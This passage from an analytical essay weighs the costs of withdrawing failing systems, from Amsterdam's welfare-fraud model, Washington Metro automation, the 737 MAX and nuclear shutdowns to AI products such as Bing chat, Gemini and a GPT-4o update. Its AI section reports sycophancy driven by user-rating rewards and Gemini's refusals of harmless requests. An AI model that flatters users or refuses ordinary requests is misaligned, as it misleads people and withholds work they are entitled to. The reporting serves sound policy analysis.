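The city chose the second measure to test fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants by that measure and two others, but worse for Dutch applicants by the last, because flags against them were more often wrong. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications in these data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones warranted investigation. When two groups differ like this, a model that makes any wrong flags cannot score equally for both groups on all four measures.

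The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had warranted investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones, and it did the reverse for the other cases. This removed most of the gap between the two groups. Men remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

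The pilot took place over about three months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The results were poor:

- The model caused more investigations than the caseworkers' method.
- It was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one.
- It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men.
- It wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of its original bias.

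Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed the first problem by raising the threshold of 0.56. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so a model trained on those cases would flag too many people. The new biases were harder to explain.

Chance may account for some of them. If half the applicants were women, a 22% gap would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged about 315 people, or a fifth of all applicants. The first version had wrongly flagged 14–18% in the earlier data. A longer trial could have shown whether chance was the cause.

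openresearch.amsterdam, a research site linked to the city, gives a different account, in which the pilot did well on its chosen metrics and ended because of political concerns. It offers no figures for this, so Lighthouse's account is better supported, although the city could not exactly reproduce its own earlier results when it ran Lighthouse's tests.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have struggled to justify a model with "enormous bias". The team had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it.

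### Was dropping Smart Check an overcorrection?

Some critics had opposed the project regardless of its results. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates told the city in 2022 that screening everybody was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that correcting one bias could leave others hidden in smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain postcodes. He also doubted that a government should judge people's future behaviour from data about the past, an objection that another year of testing would not have answered.

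Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, brought up the project's cost. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on consultants. A colleague of hers would have preferred to hire more staff to talk to residents.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that Amsterdam was returning to a biased process. The city's analysis had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the model flagged too often in the pilot. The city promised a report on caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center.

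Taking the model out of live use was not an overcorrection under the cost test. The model had shown no measurable advantage over the caseworkers and had caused more investigations, so applicants lost nothing when its use ended.

Ending the research is harder to defend. The city could have kept scoring applications without showing investigators the scores, as it had done in an earlier trial that had no consequences for applicants. If another year of such tests had cost, say, €250,000 and a working model would have saved €2.4 million a year, a chance of success of just over 10% would have been enough for the expected first-year savings to cover the cost. But the savings figure was the city's own projection, made before the pilot failed. The calculation also leaves out de Zwart's objection, since more tests would have taught nothing useful to someone who rejects this kind of profiling altogether.

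After cancelling the model, the city decided not to use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, according to Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who worked on Smart Check. One pilot of one model, with a threshold that was probably wrong, is weak evidence for such a broad rule.

### Diffuse harm and the single filmed event

Harm is *diffuse* when it consists of many separate cases, each too small or too private to attract attention. Robodebt's victims received individual letters, and most could not see that thousands of others had received the same false calculation. The time and legal fees needed to contest a debt of a few thousand dollars could easily be worth more than the debt itself.

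An algorithm in Arkansas caused similar harm when it cut disabled people's home care hours. Johnson and colleagues report that nobody in the state government could tell one recipient why their hours had been cut. Officials resisted the campaign against the algorithm, and the state abandoned the system after three years, once a court had invalidated it.

A video of a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian needs no such campaign. It shows the victim, the vehicle and the collision, and viewers can share it within minutes. The operator may dispute the cause but cannot plausibly deny the collision.

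The film is still poor evidence of how often the cars fail, which the cost test depends on. A welfare office's files contain much better evidence of how often its system fails, but somebody has to collect it. Rulings against the office are not a fair sample, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Auditors could avoid this bias by checking 100 randomly chosen debts against payslips, which would usually give the share of false debts to within ten percentage points. For Robodebt, that would have cost almost nothing compared with the eventual bill.

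Institutions therefore tend to be slow to drop a failing system when the victims are scattered and lack influence, when the budget depends on the system, and when the officials who would have to admit the fault also hold the evidence. They can act quickly when one failure is easy to see and switching the system off causes little disruption. None of these conditions is a measure of the total harm, and neither are the seven factors that Johnson and colleagues identified. There are too few cases to show which condition matters most.

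Amsterdam ended Smart Check quickly, without a film or an identifiable victim to prompt it. The city had decided in advance to measure how often the model wrongly flagged people in different groups, the savings were still a projection, and caseworkers could take over at once. Groot Wassink also expected political criticism if the city kept a biased model, and that may have mattered as much as the measurements. Rotterdam used a comparable welfare fraud model but told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Lighthouse ran such tests and in 2023 reported bias against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers.

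## What did earlier withdrawals of automation and other risky technology show?

Most rollbacks of AI systems are too recent for anyone to have measured all the losses they caused. Withdrawals of subway automation, airliners and nuclear reactors have longer records. After the accidents involving Washington's subway, the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant, investigators also worked out what had failed, so it is possible to check whether each withdrawal removed the fault or something else.

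### Washington's subway after the 2009 collision

On 22 June 2009, a Washington subway train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the driver of the moving train. Her train was under *automatic train operation*, in which a computer controls acceleration and braking while a human driver monitors it.

In *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the crash to the equipment that detects trains. Electrical circuits in the track normally show the control system where each train is. A module in one circuit was producing a stray signal that resembled the signal for empty track, so the system failed to detect the stopped train and commanded the one behind it to travel at 55 mph. Investigators found that the emergency brake button had been pressed.

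The computer that drove the train had followed a false instruction from another part of the system. *Rail Automation Program Update*, a 2023 presentation by WMATA, the agency that runs the subway (known locally as Metro), describes the two parts. *Automatic train protection* is the fail-safe layer, which limits a train's speed whether a person or a computer is driving. *Automatic train operation*, which drives the train, is an additional layer and is "non-vital", meaning that safety is not supposed to depend on it.

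Within a day, Metro ordered its drivers to take over, according to the local news site Greater Greater Washington. The general manager, John Catoe, called this a precaution until the investigation and Metro's own review provided more information. The order was reasonable because nobody yet knew which part had failed. Manual driving may also have given some protection against a false speed command. The driver of the moving train had just told her passengers there was another train ahead, so she might have gone more slowly if she had been controlling the speed. But manual drivers rely on the same track circuits, and a driver who trusted the signal could have made the same mistake as the computer.

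In 2005 the same kind of fault had caused two near-collisions close to Rosslyn station, and Metro devised a better circuit test in response. But none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after the 2009 crash had heard of the test. The NTSB concluded that it would have revealed the fault at Fort Totten, and named Metro's failure to use it throughout the system as part of the probable cause. Metro had under-reacted to the near misses, much as NASA did when insulation damaged a booster on the shuttle Atlantis.

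After the crash, Metro began checking its 3,000 track circuits twice a day for lost trains. By June 2010 it had tested every circuit that used the suspect component type. It replaced four sets of modules that had the fault and another four that gave unsatisfactory results. Reason's *After 12 Years of False Starts, D.C. Metro Once Again Plots Return* puts the later cost of replacing 1,700 track circuits at $106 million. Drivers continued to operate the trains by hand despite this work.

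### Why a temporary stop lasted fifteen years

Metro had called its halt to automatic trains temporary but had not said what would end it. METRO Magazine's *D.C. Metro bringing back computer-driven trains 5 years after fatal crash* (2014) describes a plan to automate half a dozen Red Line trains a day outside rush hour. Metro ran automatic trains on that line for a few months in 2015, then stopped again. A passenger's death and two derailments around that time led managers to spend their money and attention on worn track and cables instead.

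By 2019 an official at the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, the subway's safety regulator, did not expect automatic driving to return within five years (WTOP, 2019). The suspension had by then created new obstacles, since many drivers who had used the automatic system in service no longer drove trains and the departments that maintained the signals were short of staff. Metro had also introduced rules to protect track workers that conflicted with automatic driving. In a 2021 audit, the commission found that Metro was preparing to restore automation without following its own safety certification procedures.

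In later overnight tests, some trains received commands to exceed their intended speeds, and some went through stations at full speed, according to NBC Washington's *Metro's not ready for automated train control, safety oversight group says*. A similar loss of human skill can follow the withdrawal of an AI system, except that here people had forgotten how to run the automated system.

### What changed when automation came back

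Metro restored automatic doors first and then automatic driving. Automatic driving returned to the Red Line on 15 December 2024, the Green and Yellow lines on 23 May 2025 and the remaining three lines on 15 June 2025. The regulator had to approve each step. WMATA's *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation* (2025) explains that drivers remain in the cab and take over in bad weather, when trains in both directions share a track, or when people are working on the line.

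Metro's records show both the benefits and the main new problem. Sundaram's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025) gives the running times and the early count of red signals. WMATA's *Safety & System Readiness Update* (2026) gives the trip times, costs and latest overrun rate, and The GW Hatchet (2025) gives the overrun count for 2023.

| Measure | Before, or on manual lines | With automatic driving |
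|---|---|---|
| Red Line, end to end | 70 minutes | 66 minutes at first, then 62 |
| Average passenger trip | 25 minutes | 23.5 minutes |
| Operating cost per mile | $13.25 | $12.38 |
| Trains passing a red signal, December 2024 to early June 2025 | 3 on manual lines | 0 on the Red Line |
| Trains overshooting a station | 144 in all of 2023 | 7.5 a day |

The shorter journeys were not all due to automation, because Metro raised its speed limits at the same time. On outer stretches of three lines, the limit rose from 55 mph to 65 or 75 mph. Metro has not published figures that separate the effects of the two changes.

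The evidence on red signals is encouraging but limited. Running a red signal can cause a collision, and by June 2026 no train under automatic control had run one since the system-wide launch a year earlier. But a difference of three to none could easily be due to chance. The number of red signal overruns across the whole subway has not clearly fallen either. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *W 0429 Red Signal Overrun Dulles Rail Yard September 7 2026* (2026) reports 11 in 2025 and nine in the first months of 2026. Seven of the 11 happened in rail yards, so automating passenger service could not have prevented most of them.

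The new problem is that trains overshoot stations, stopping beyond the end marker on the platform, where they cannot let passengers on or off. An overshooting train might hit somebody working on the track or leave passengers unable to get out in an emergency. The commission's *WMSC Meeting Minutes for 4 8 2025* (2025) record that in the Red Line's first 16 weeks, trains overshot 217 times under automatic control and 21 times under manual control. The commission refused to let Metro extend automation to other lines until Metro had dealt with the hazard.

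Metro suspected that two buttons in the cab, one of which cancelled the next station stop, had caused some of the overshoots, according to the commission's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025). Metro blamed electromagnetic interference for overshoots at Judiciary Square station. The commission's *WMSC Meeting Minutes for 5 13 2025* (2025) list what it wanted before any expansion, including proof that Metro was disabling the cancel button, a schedule for checking a software update and a detailed analysis of every overshoot. The Green and Yellow lines had 28 overshoots under automatic control in their first nine days of automation, according to Sundaram. The commission's *Annual Report on WMSC Operations* (2026) credits Metro's fixes with keeping the number lower than on the Red Line after its launch.

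The number of overshoots rose again once the other lines switched to automatic operation. At 7.5 a day, trains would overshoot about 2,700 times a year, 19 times the 2023 count. Trains still stop correctly almost every time. On the Red Line, 99.98% of nearly 1.16 million automatic stops were correct. The commission says Metro should reduce the overshoots before applying for approval to use automatic operation system-wide, although trains already run that way under temporary notices.

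These overshoots were an old problem. In April 2025 the commission compared the projected Red Line total of about 360 overshoots a year with the 1996 level, which had prompted federal experts to call for a systematic study. Fifteen years of manual driving had suppressed the fault but hadn't helped engineers fix it, because they had almost no automatic stops to study.

Fifteen years without automation cost Metro roughly $105–150 million, based on the $7–10 million a year it expected automation to save. Passengers also lost time. If automation accounts for the whole saving of 1.5 minutes per trip, every 100 million trips took a combined 2.5 million hours longer without it. But manual driving avoided many overshoots, and it may have provided some protection in the first year, while technicians checked the circuits.

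The first year was therefore a sensible pause. The case for extending it weakened once Metro had tested the circuits, so the later years were probably an overcorrection. They seem to have resulted more from neglect than from fear. Metro had urgent track problems after 2015, and fixing those first may have saved more lives than restoring automation would have. Metro has since become more ambitious about automation. According to Fortune's *The transit world is where innovation goes to die* (2026), Washington recently advanced a plan that could give computers full control of one line.

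### The Boeing 737 MAX

US regulators made opposite decisions after the two crashes of the 737 MAX. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Boeing had given the plane software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

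The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the plane keep flying and ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault while Boeing worked on new software. Within weeks, FAA staff estimated that the fault, if uncorrected, could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A committee of the US House of Representatives made the estimate public a year later.

The FAA's estimate was weaker evidence for a grounding than it sounds, because it covered a future fleet of about 4,800 planes over some 45 years, which works out at one crash every three years. Fewer than a tenth of those planes were in service. On the FAA's figures, the chance of another crash in the next 19 weeks was about 1%, and the expected number of deaths was below two. The cost test would have favoured letting the planes fly while Boeing repaired the software.

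An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed 19 weeks after Lion Air's, killing 157 people. A risk estimate that was too low is a much more likely explanation than extraordinary bad luck. FAA staff had assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. The Lion Air crew had already failed to save their plane, though they did not have the instructions the FAA sent out afterwards. Regulators could have tested the assumption by putting ordinary airline crews in simulators with the same confusing set of alarms.

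So not grounding the planes in 2018 was an under-reaction, though it looked acceptable in theory. The failure was new, every plane had it, and the general safety record of airliners was a poor guide to how crews would cope.

China grounded the 737 MAX a day after its second crash. Europe followed, and then the United States, on 13 March 2019. By then the plane had made roughly half a million flights, so its record was about four fatal crashes per million flights, many times the average for modern airliners. If each of the 387 planes had kept making four or five flights a day for the next 20 months, they would have made about a million flights and, at the same rate, had about four more crashes. This estimate is rough because it is based on only two crashes. But airlines replaced the 737 MAX mostly with older models that had far better records, or cancelled flights, so the grounding made flying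 safer.

The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020, with conditions aimed at the fault. The new software compares two sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot overpower the pilots. Airlines had to train pilots in simulators and test each plane before it carried passengers. The review also found problems that had not contributed to either crash, including a flaw in the flight-control computer and wires that ran too close together. European regulators did their own review and approved the plane two months later, while Chinese airlines did not resume flying it until 2023.

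In January 2020, with ten months of the 737 MAX grounding still to come, Boeing estimated its costs at more than $18 billion. Much of that was compensation to airlines, which shifted losses from them to Boeing. Even so, costs this large might make a regulator hesitate to ground a plane. They were also many times what the simulator tests would have cost in 2018.

### A limit on production

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off a new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in mid-air. Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production* (2025) notes that the plane was missing four key bolts. The FAA grounded planes with the same panel the next day and let them fly again after inspections, about three weeks later.

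Inspecting the panels could not reveal other mistakes at Boeing's factory, so the FAA also barred Boeing from making more than 38 of the planes a month, which Reuters calls unprecedented. A production cap leaves existing planes in service and Boeing in business, but prevents the company from building faster until it can show that it is building properly.

At first the cap had little effect because Boeing could not reach it. Investigations and a strike of almost eight weeks kept output well below 38 jets a month during 2024, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. Boeing reached the limit in the second quarter of 2025. That October, the FAA raised it to 42 after inspectors reviewed the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). Boeing's chief executive expected an eventual rise to about 47, according to Flying's *Boeing Allowed to Increase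 737 Max Production*.

The FAA also gave back some of the power to certify finished planes that it had taken from Boeing after the crashes. Boeing and FAA staff now certify planes in alternate weeks, so inspectors can compare the company's work with their own. Aviation regulators had earlier used similar steps to let twin-engine airliners fly farther from the nearest airport. The production cap seems a better fit for a manufacturing problem than a long grounding would have been. But slower production does not by itself ensure that workers install every bolt, and nobody yet knows how much of any improvement came from the cap rather than the extra inspections.

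### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

Economists have measured the harm done by the energy sources that replaced nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and disabled its emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner had calculated three years earlier that such a wave was possible but had not raised the plant's defences. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the owner, the government and the regulators.

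Before the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan had 54 reactors, which supplied nearly 30% of its electricity. The shutdown was gradual because reactors in Japan must stop for inspection about every 13 months, and most that stopped after the accident did not get permission to restart. None was running by May 2012. Two restarted and ran for about a year, but Japan had no nuclear power from September 2013 until August 2015. Utilities burned more imported gas, oil and coal instead, and electricity became more expensive.

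Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated how many people died because of the higher electricity prices. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, in some cases by more than a third. The economists used these differences to estimate how much electricity use fell, then examined deaths and temperatures in 21 large cities. Higher prices led to more deaths in very cold weather, presumably because people heated their homes less.

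Neidell and colleagues estimated that stopping nuclear production in Japan caused at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in the cities they studied. Those cities contained 28% of the country's population, so the national total would be about 4,600 if the rest of the country responded in the same way. They cite about 1,230 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima, and the government has attributed one death to radiation. They concluded that stopping nuclear production probably killed more people than the accident.

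Fuel prices and a weaker yen also raised electricity bills in these years, and their influence is hard to remove completely. The estimate also omits deaths from the extra air pollution and from a government campaign to save power. In *Energy Saving May Kill*, He and Tanaka found that this campaign increased deaths on extremely hot days because people used less air conditioning.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that closing other reactors could only prevent future accidents, so the deaths from higher prices should be compared with the expected deaths from those accidents.

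Japan had one reactor disaster, Fukushima, in about 1,500 *reactor-years* (one reactor running for one year). At that rate, the 50 reactors left after the accident would have a disaster roughly every 30 years, so shutting them down for four years would avoid about a 13% chance of another. If another disaster killed as many people as the Fukushima evacuation did, the shutdown would prevent about 160 deaths on average, far fewer than even the lower estimate of the deaths the shutdown caused.

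Comparing the financial costs leads to a similar conclusion. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at ¥21.5 trillion, 13% of which is about ¥2.8 trillion. Japan's industry ministry estimated that replacing nuclear power added ¥3.6 trillion to the country's fuel bill in the 2013 financial year alone.

One accident is too little evidence to estimate a rate reliably, and the true risk in 2011 may have been higher. Other plants had the same weak regulator, and nobody had yet checked their defences against a larger wave. That justified stopping them for inspection, but not keeping all of them off for years, since the government could have inspected and restarted the best-protected sites first. It could also have subsidised heating in cold regions, which would have avoided many of the deaths without restarting any reactors.

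Japan set up a new regulator in 2012 and published stricter rules on tsunamis and emergency power the next year. Each reactor must meet them before it restarts. Fourteen had done so by the end of 2024.

### Germany's phase-out and the value of avoiding a disaster

German reactors do not face tsunamis, and an official safety review in 2011 found them better protected against flooding and power cuts than Fukushima had been. Germany nevertheless closed eight of its 17 reactors that year and set closing dates for the rest. The last three shut in April 2023.

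*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the electricity lost in the phase-out. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on hourly records to predict how much each power plant would produce under given conditions. They then compared the actual system with a simulated one that kept its nuclear plants.

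The paper estimated the net cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version, from 2019, estimated $12 billion and about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Such totals depend heavily on how many deaths researchers attribute to pollution and what value they put on a life.

Could avoiding a nuclear disaster be worth that much? By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had two disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. At the same rate, eight reactors would have one about every 900 years. The Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima was worth about €180 billion, so closing the eight avoided an expected loss of

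8 × (2 ÷ 14,500) × €180 billion ≈ €0.2 billion a year.

The phase-out cost 15 to 40 times the expected loss from an accident. An accident ten times as expensive as Fukushima would raise the expected loss to €2 billion, still below the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost.

Supporters of the phase-out can object that an average over the past is a poor guide to the worst possible accident, especially in a densely populated country. They can also argue that a disaster that empties a region is worse than the same number of deaths spread across a continent, because it destroys communities as well as lives. Many people share that view, and economists don't agree on how much extra weight to give such a disaster. But anyone who relies on this argument should state the weight they use, which would have to be at least 15 to justify the phase-out on these figures.

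Other objections concern what would have happened without the phase-out. A German government had already passed a law to end nuclear power, and a later one had extended the reactors' lives only months before Fukushima, so some closures might have happened anyway. If the phase-out sped up investment in wind and solar power, a comparison that assumes the same investment without it overstates the cost. The European limit on carbon emissions may also have forced other countries to offset part of Germany's extra emissions, though this would not have helped people living near German coal plants.

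On the available evidence, closing the eight reactors while coal plants kept running was probably an overcorrection, because closing the coal plants first would have saved more lives.

### Did the stops remove the fault?

| Stop | What had failed | What the stop removed | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's subway, 2009 | Track circuits that detect trains | The computer that drove the trains | Drivers relying on the same circuits |
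| 737 MAX, 2019 | Software that trusted one sensor | Every plane with that software | Mostly older airliners with better records |
| 737 MAX production, 2024 | Boeing's control of assembly | Growth in output | Fewer new planes |
| Japan's reactors, 2011–2015 | Flood defences and the regulator | All reactors, whatever their defences | Imported fuel and colder homes |
| Germany's reactors, 2011 | Nothing comparable in Germany | The eight reactors closed first | Coal and imported electricity |

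Only the 737 MAX grounding removed the faulty technology and replaced it with something safer. Japan's nuclear shutdown also removed the fault, along with many reactors that may not have had it, but what replaced the reactors caused deaths. In Washington, technicians dealt with the fault by testing and replacing circuits, which they could have done whether a person or a computer was driving the trains.

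How long each system took to return depended less on the number of deaths than on whether anyone had defined what a safe return required. The 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, but the plane was back in 20 months because engineers had a specific fault to fix and regulators a list of conditions to check. The Washington Metro collision killed nine, and automatic trains took more than 15 years to return. Metro could have tied its order to the circuit tests and set a date in 2010 to decide whether to lift it. Its managers would then have had to justify keeping the computers off.

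## What happens when an AI product is pulled or banned, and how does it come back?

In five well-documented AI cases from 2023 to 2025, the products came back much sooner than Washington's automatic trains did. Within a year, users had regained most of what they had lost, and in one case they did so within about a day.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | Time to return | Stated condition for return |
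|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's chatbot, February 2023 | Strange replies in long chats | Chats of more than five exchanges | 24 days to reach 15 exchanges, 15 weeks to reach 30 | None |
| Gemini, February 2024 | Historically wrong pictures | All images of people | Six months for paying users, about a year for others | "Extensive testing" |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattery | One update | About a day to restore the earlier version | None needed |
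| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | Privacy and lack of age checks | The whole service | 28 days | A list of legal demands |
| ChatGPT in New York City schools, January 2023 | Cheating, safety and accuracy | Use on school networks and devices | Over four months | None |

These cases are unrepresentative. They are famous partly because the products came back, and most public AI failures don't lead to a withdrawal. The cases are more useful for showing what each withdrawal or ban achieved and why it ended.

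### Bing's chat limits

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, to its Bing search engine and let a limited group of people try it. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, reports that Bing could become repetitive in chats of 15 or more questions and that users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* notes that some replies were rude.

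On 17 February Microsoft limited Bing Chat users to five turns per chat and 50 per day. A turn is one question and one reply. It then raised the limits in seven steps. Its executives announced most of the increases on Twitter, and news sites reported them, for example in Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023), Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session* and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023).

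| Date in 2023 | Turns per chat | Turns per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Microsoft |
| By 22 February | 6 | 60 | Microsoft |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Neowin |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 | Neowin |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Windows Central |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 | Neowin |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 | Tech Newsday |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Neowin |

The first limit, five turns per chat, was far below the 15 questions at which Microsoft had noticed trouble. Microsoft justified it by saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures don't cover chats of six to 14 turns, which matter most in judging whether the limit was too strict. The limit cut those chats short, though there was little evidence that they went wrong.

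A limit of ten turns would have been milder, but Microsoft had seen only a week of public use and could not be sure that shorter chats were safe. If the five-turn limit was an overcorrection, it was a small one, because it inconvenienced people testing a preview and Microsoft began to relax it within days.

Keeping the chatbot running also let Microsoft watch how it behaved at six, eight and ten turns before allowing 15. The company said it had released the preview because internal testing would not typically produce such long and intricate chats. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogged about the episode, pointed to evidence of earlier misbehaviour, so the problem may have been less of a surprise than Microsoft's explanation suggests.

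It is unclear whether Microsoft ever fixed the underlying fault. Willison also described aggressive new filters that cut off conversations when users encouraged Bing to discuss its own opinions or feelings. The filters may have made longer chats safer without changing how the model handled them. When Microsoft updated its document *The new Bing* (2023) in April, it was still using turn limits to control "conversational drift" and was evaluating other approaches. By then, it allowed longer chats than those that had caused the trouble.

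### Gemini's images of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures in which Gemini had given historical figures the wrong ethnicity, often leaving out white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, but Gemini could still draw other things.

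The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice-president, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid the known faults of image generators. Someone who asks for a picture of football players, for example, probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning did not allow for requests where variety was plainly wrong, such as those for a particular historical setting. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

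Google's tuning therefore overcorrected by applying a remedy for a real bias too widely. Li and Zhao describe the same mistake in companies' rules for customer service.

Gemini began generating images of people again in late August 2024, using a new image model, Imagen 3. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, paying users got the feature first, starting in English. Google had improved its test sets and had people deliberately try to make the system fail. Google still did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people, any depictions of minors, or excessively violent or sexual scenes. 9to5Google reported that free users got access about a year after the pause.

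There is no good basis for calling Google's pause an overcorrection, because Google published no figures for the harm from the wrong pictures or for the benefit lost in the pause. The harm was mostly offence and embarrassment, and the lost benefit was a feature that people could find in other products. Instead of pausing the feature, Google could have blocked only requests that mentioned a historical period or an ethnic group. That would have preserved most ordinary uses, but a model that misread harmless requests might have applied such a filter badly. Google could also have removed the tuning, at the risk of bringing back the original bias.

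The extra months that free users waited are weak evidence of caution, because the delay also helped Google sell subscriptions. During that time, Gemini offered them early access if they subscribed.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It could also endorse their doubts, fuel their anger or urge them to act on impulse.

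OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail. In one stage of training, several *reward signals* score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

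OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back before paying users, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

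OpenAI called its reversal of the GPT‑4o update a rollback, but it was a patch, because ChatGPT kept all its permissions. The reversal was clearly justified. Users lost whatever improvements the update contained and got back a model they had been using a few days earlier. The possible harm from keeping the update was much larger, since 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

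The decision to release the update is harder to defend. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the model scored well on standard tests and a small group of users seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Many users enjoy flattery, so it can raise the ratings that are supposed to reveal faults, and trying the update on more people would not have solved this problem. A week's delay to investigate the testers' doubts would have done little harm.

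OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- It would add tests for sycophancy.
- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, could block a release even if the only evidence was testers' judgement.
- Volunteers would try some updates before everyone else.
- It would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

If OpenAI had only restored the old model, its next update might have had the same fault. These promises address why the fault got through, but a post written a week after the failure cannot show whether OpenAI kept them.

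### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and OpenAI blocked access from all Italian internet addresses. The service returned on 28 April after talks and improvements, according to Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*.

According to a later judgment by Rome's civil court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), the Garante accused OpenAI of failing to notify it of a data breach on 20 March, not showing a legal basis for training models on personal data, having an inadequate privacy policy and having no system for checking users' ages. In April 2023 the regulator set conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object, introduce age checks and run a public information campaign.

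OpenAI did enough to get the ban lifted, but by the regulator's account it had not fixed everything when ChatGPT returned. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the Garante announced a €15 million fine in December 2024. The Garante still maintained that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, and it also accused the company of failing to carry out the information campaign.

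The court suspended OpenAI's fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land explains that the ruling depends almost entirely on one procedural point of EU data protection law. The ruling therefore removed the penalty but did not establish that OpenAI had handled personal data lawfully.

The ban could prevent only part of the harm the Garante was worried about. It stopped OpenAI from collecting new chats in Italy and made it harder for Italian children to use the service. But it could not remove Italians' data from models OpenAI had already trained, and people in other countries could still ask ChatGPT about Italians.

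The Garante had the milder option of setting deadlines while the service kept running. It continued its investigation for about 18 months after ChatGPT returned, so it did not need a ban to investigate. The best argument for the ban is that it put pressure on OpenAI, which might have moved more slowly under the threat of a fine alone. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without the ban, but several researchers have tried to measure how much the ban harmed Italians.

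### Did Italian programmers produce less?

In the first estimate, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered.

They used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Their data covered 1,786 users in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France, where ChatGPT was still available. They compared the last Monday and Tuesday before the ban with the first Monday and Tuesday after it, using a method called *difference-in-differences*:

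effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (comparison countries after − comparison countries before).

Subtracting the change in Austria and France removes anything that affected all three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter. The result is reliable only if Italian developers would otherwise have followed the same pattern as Austrian and French developers.

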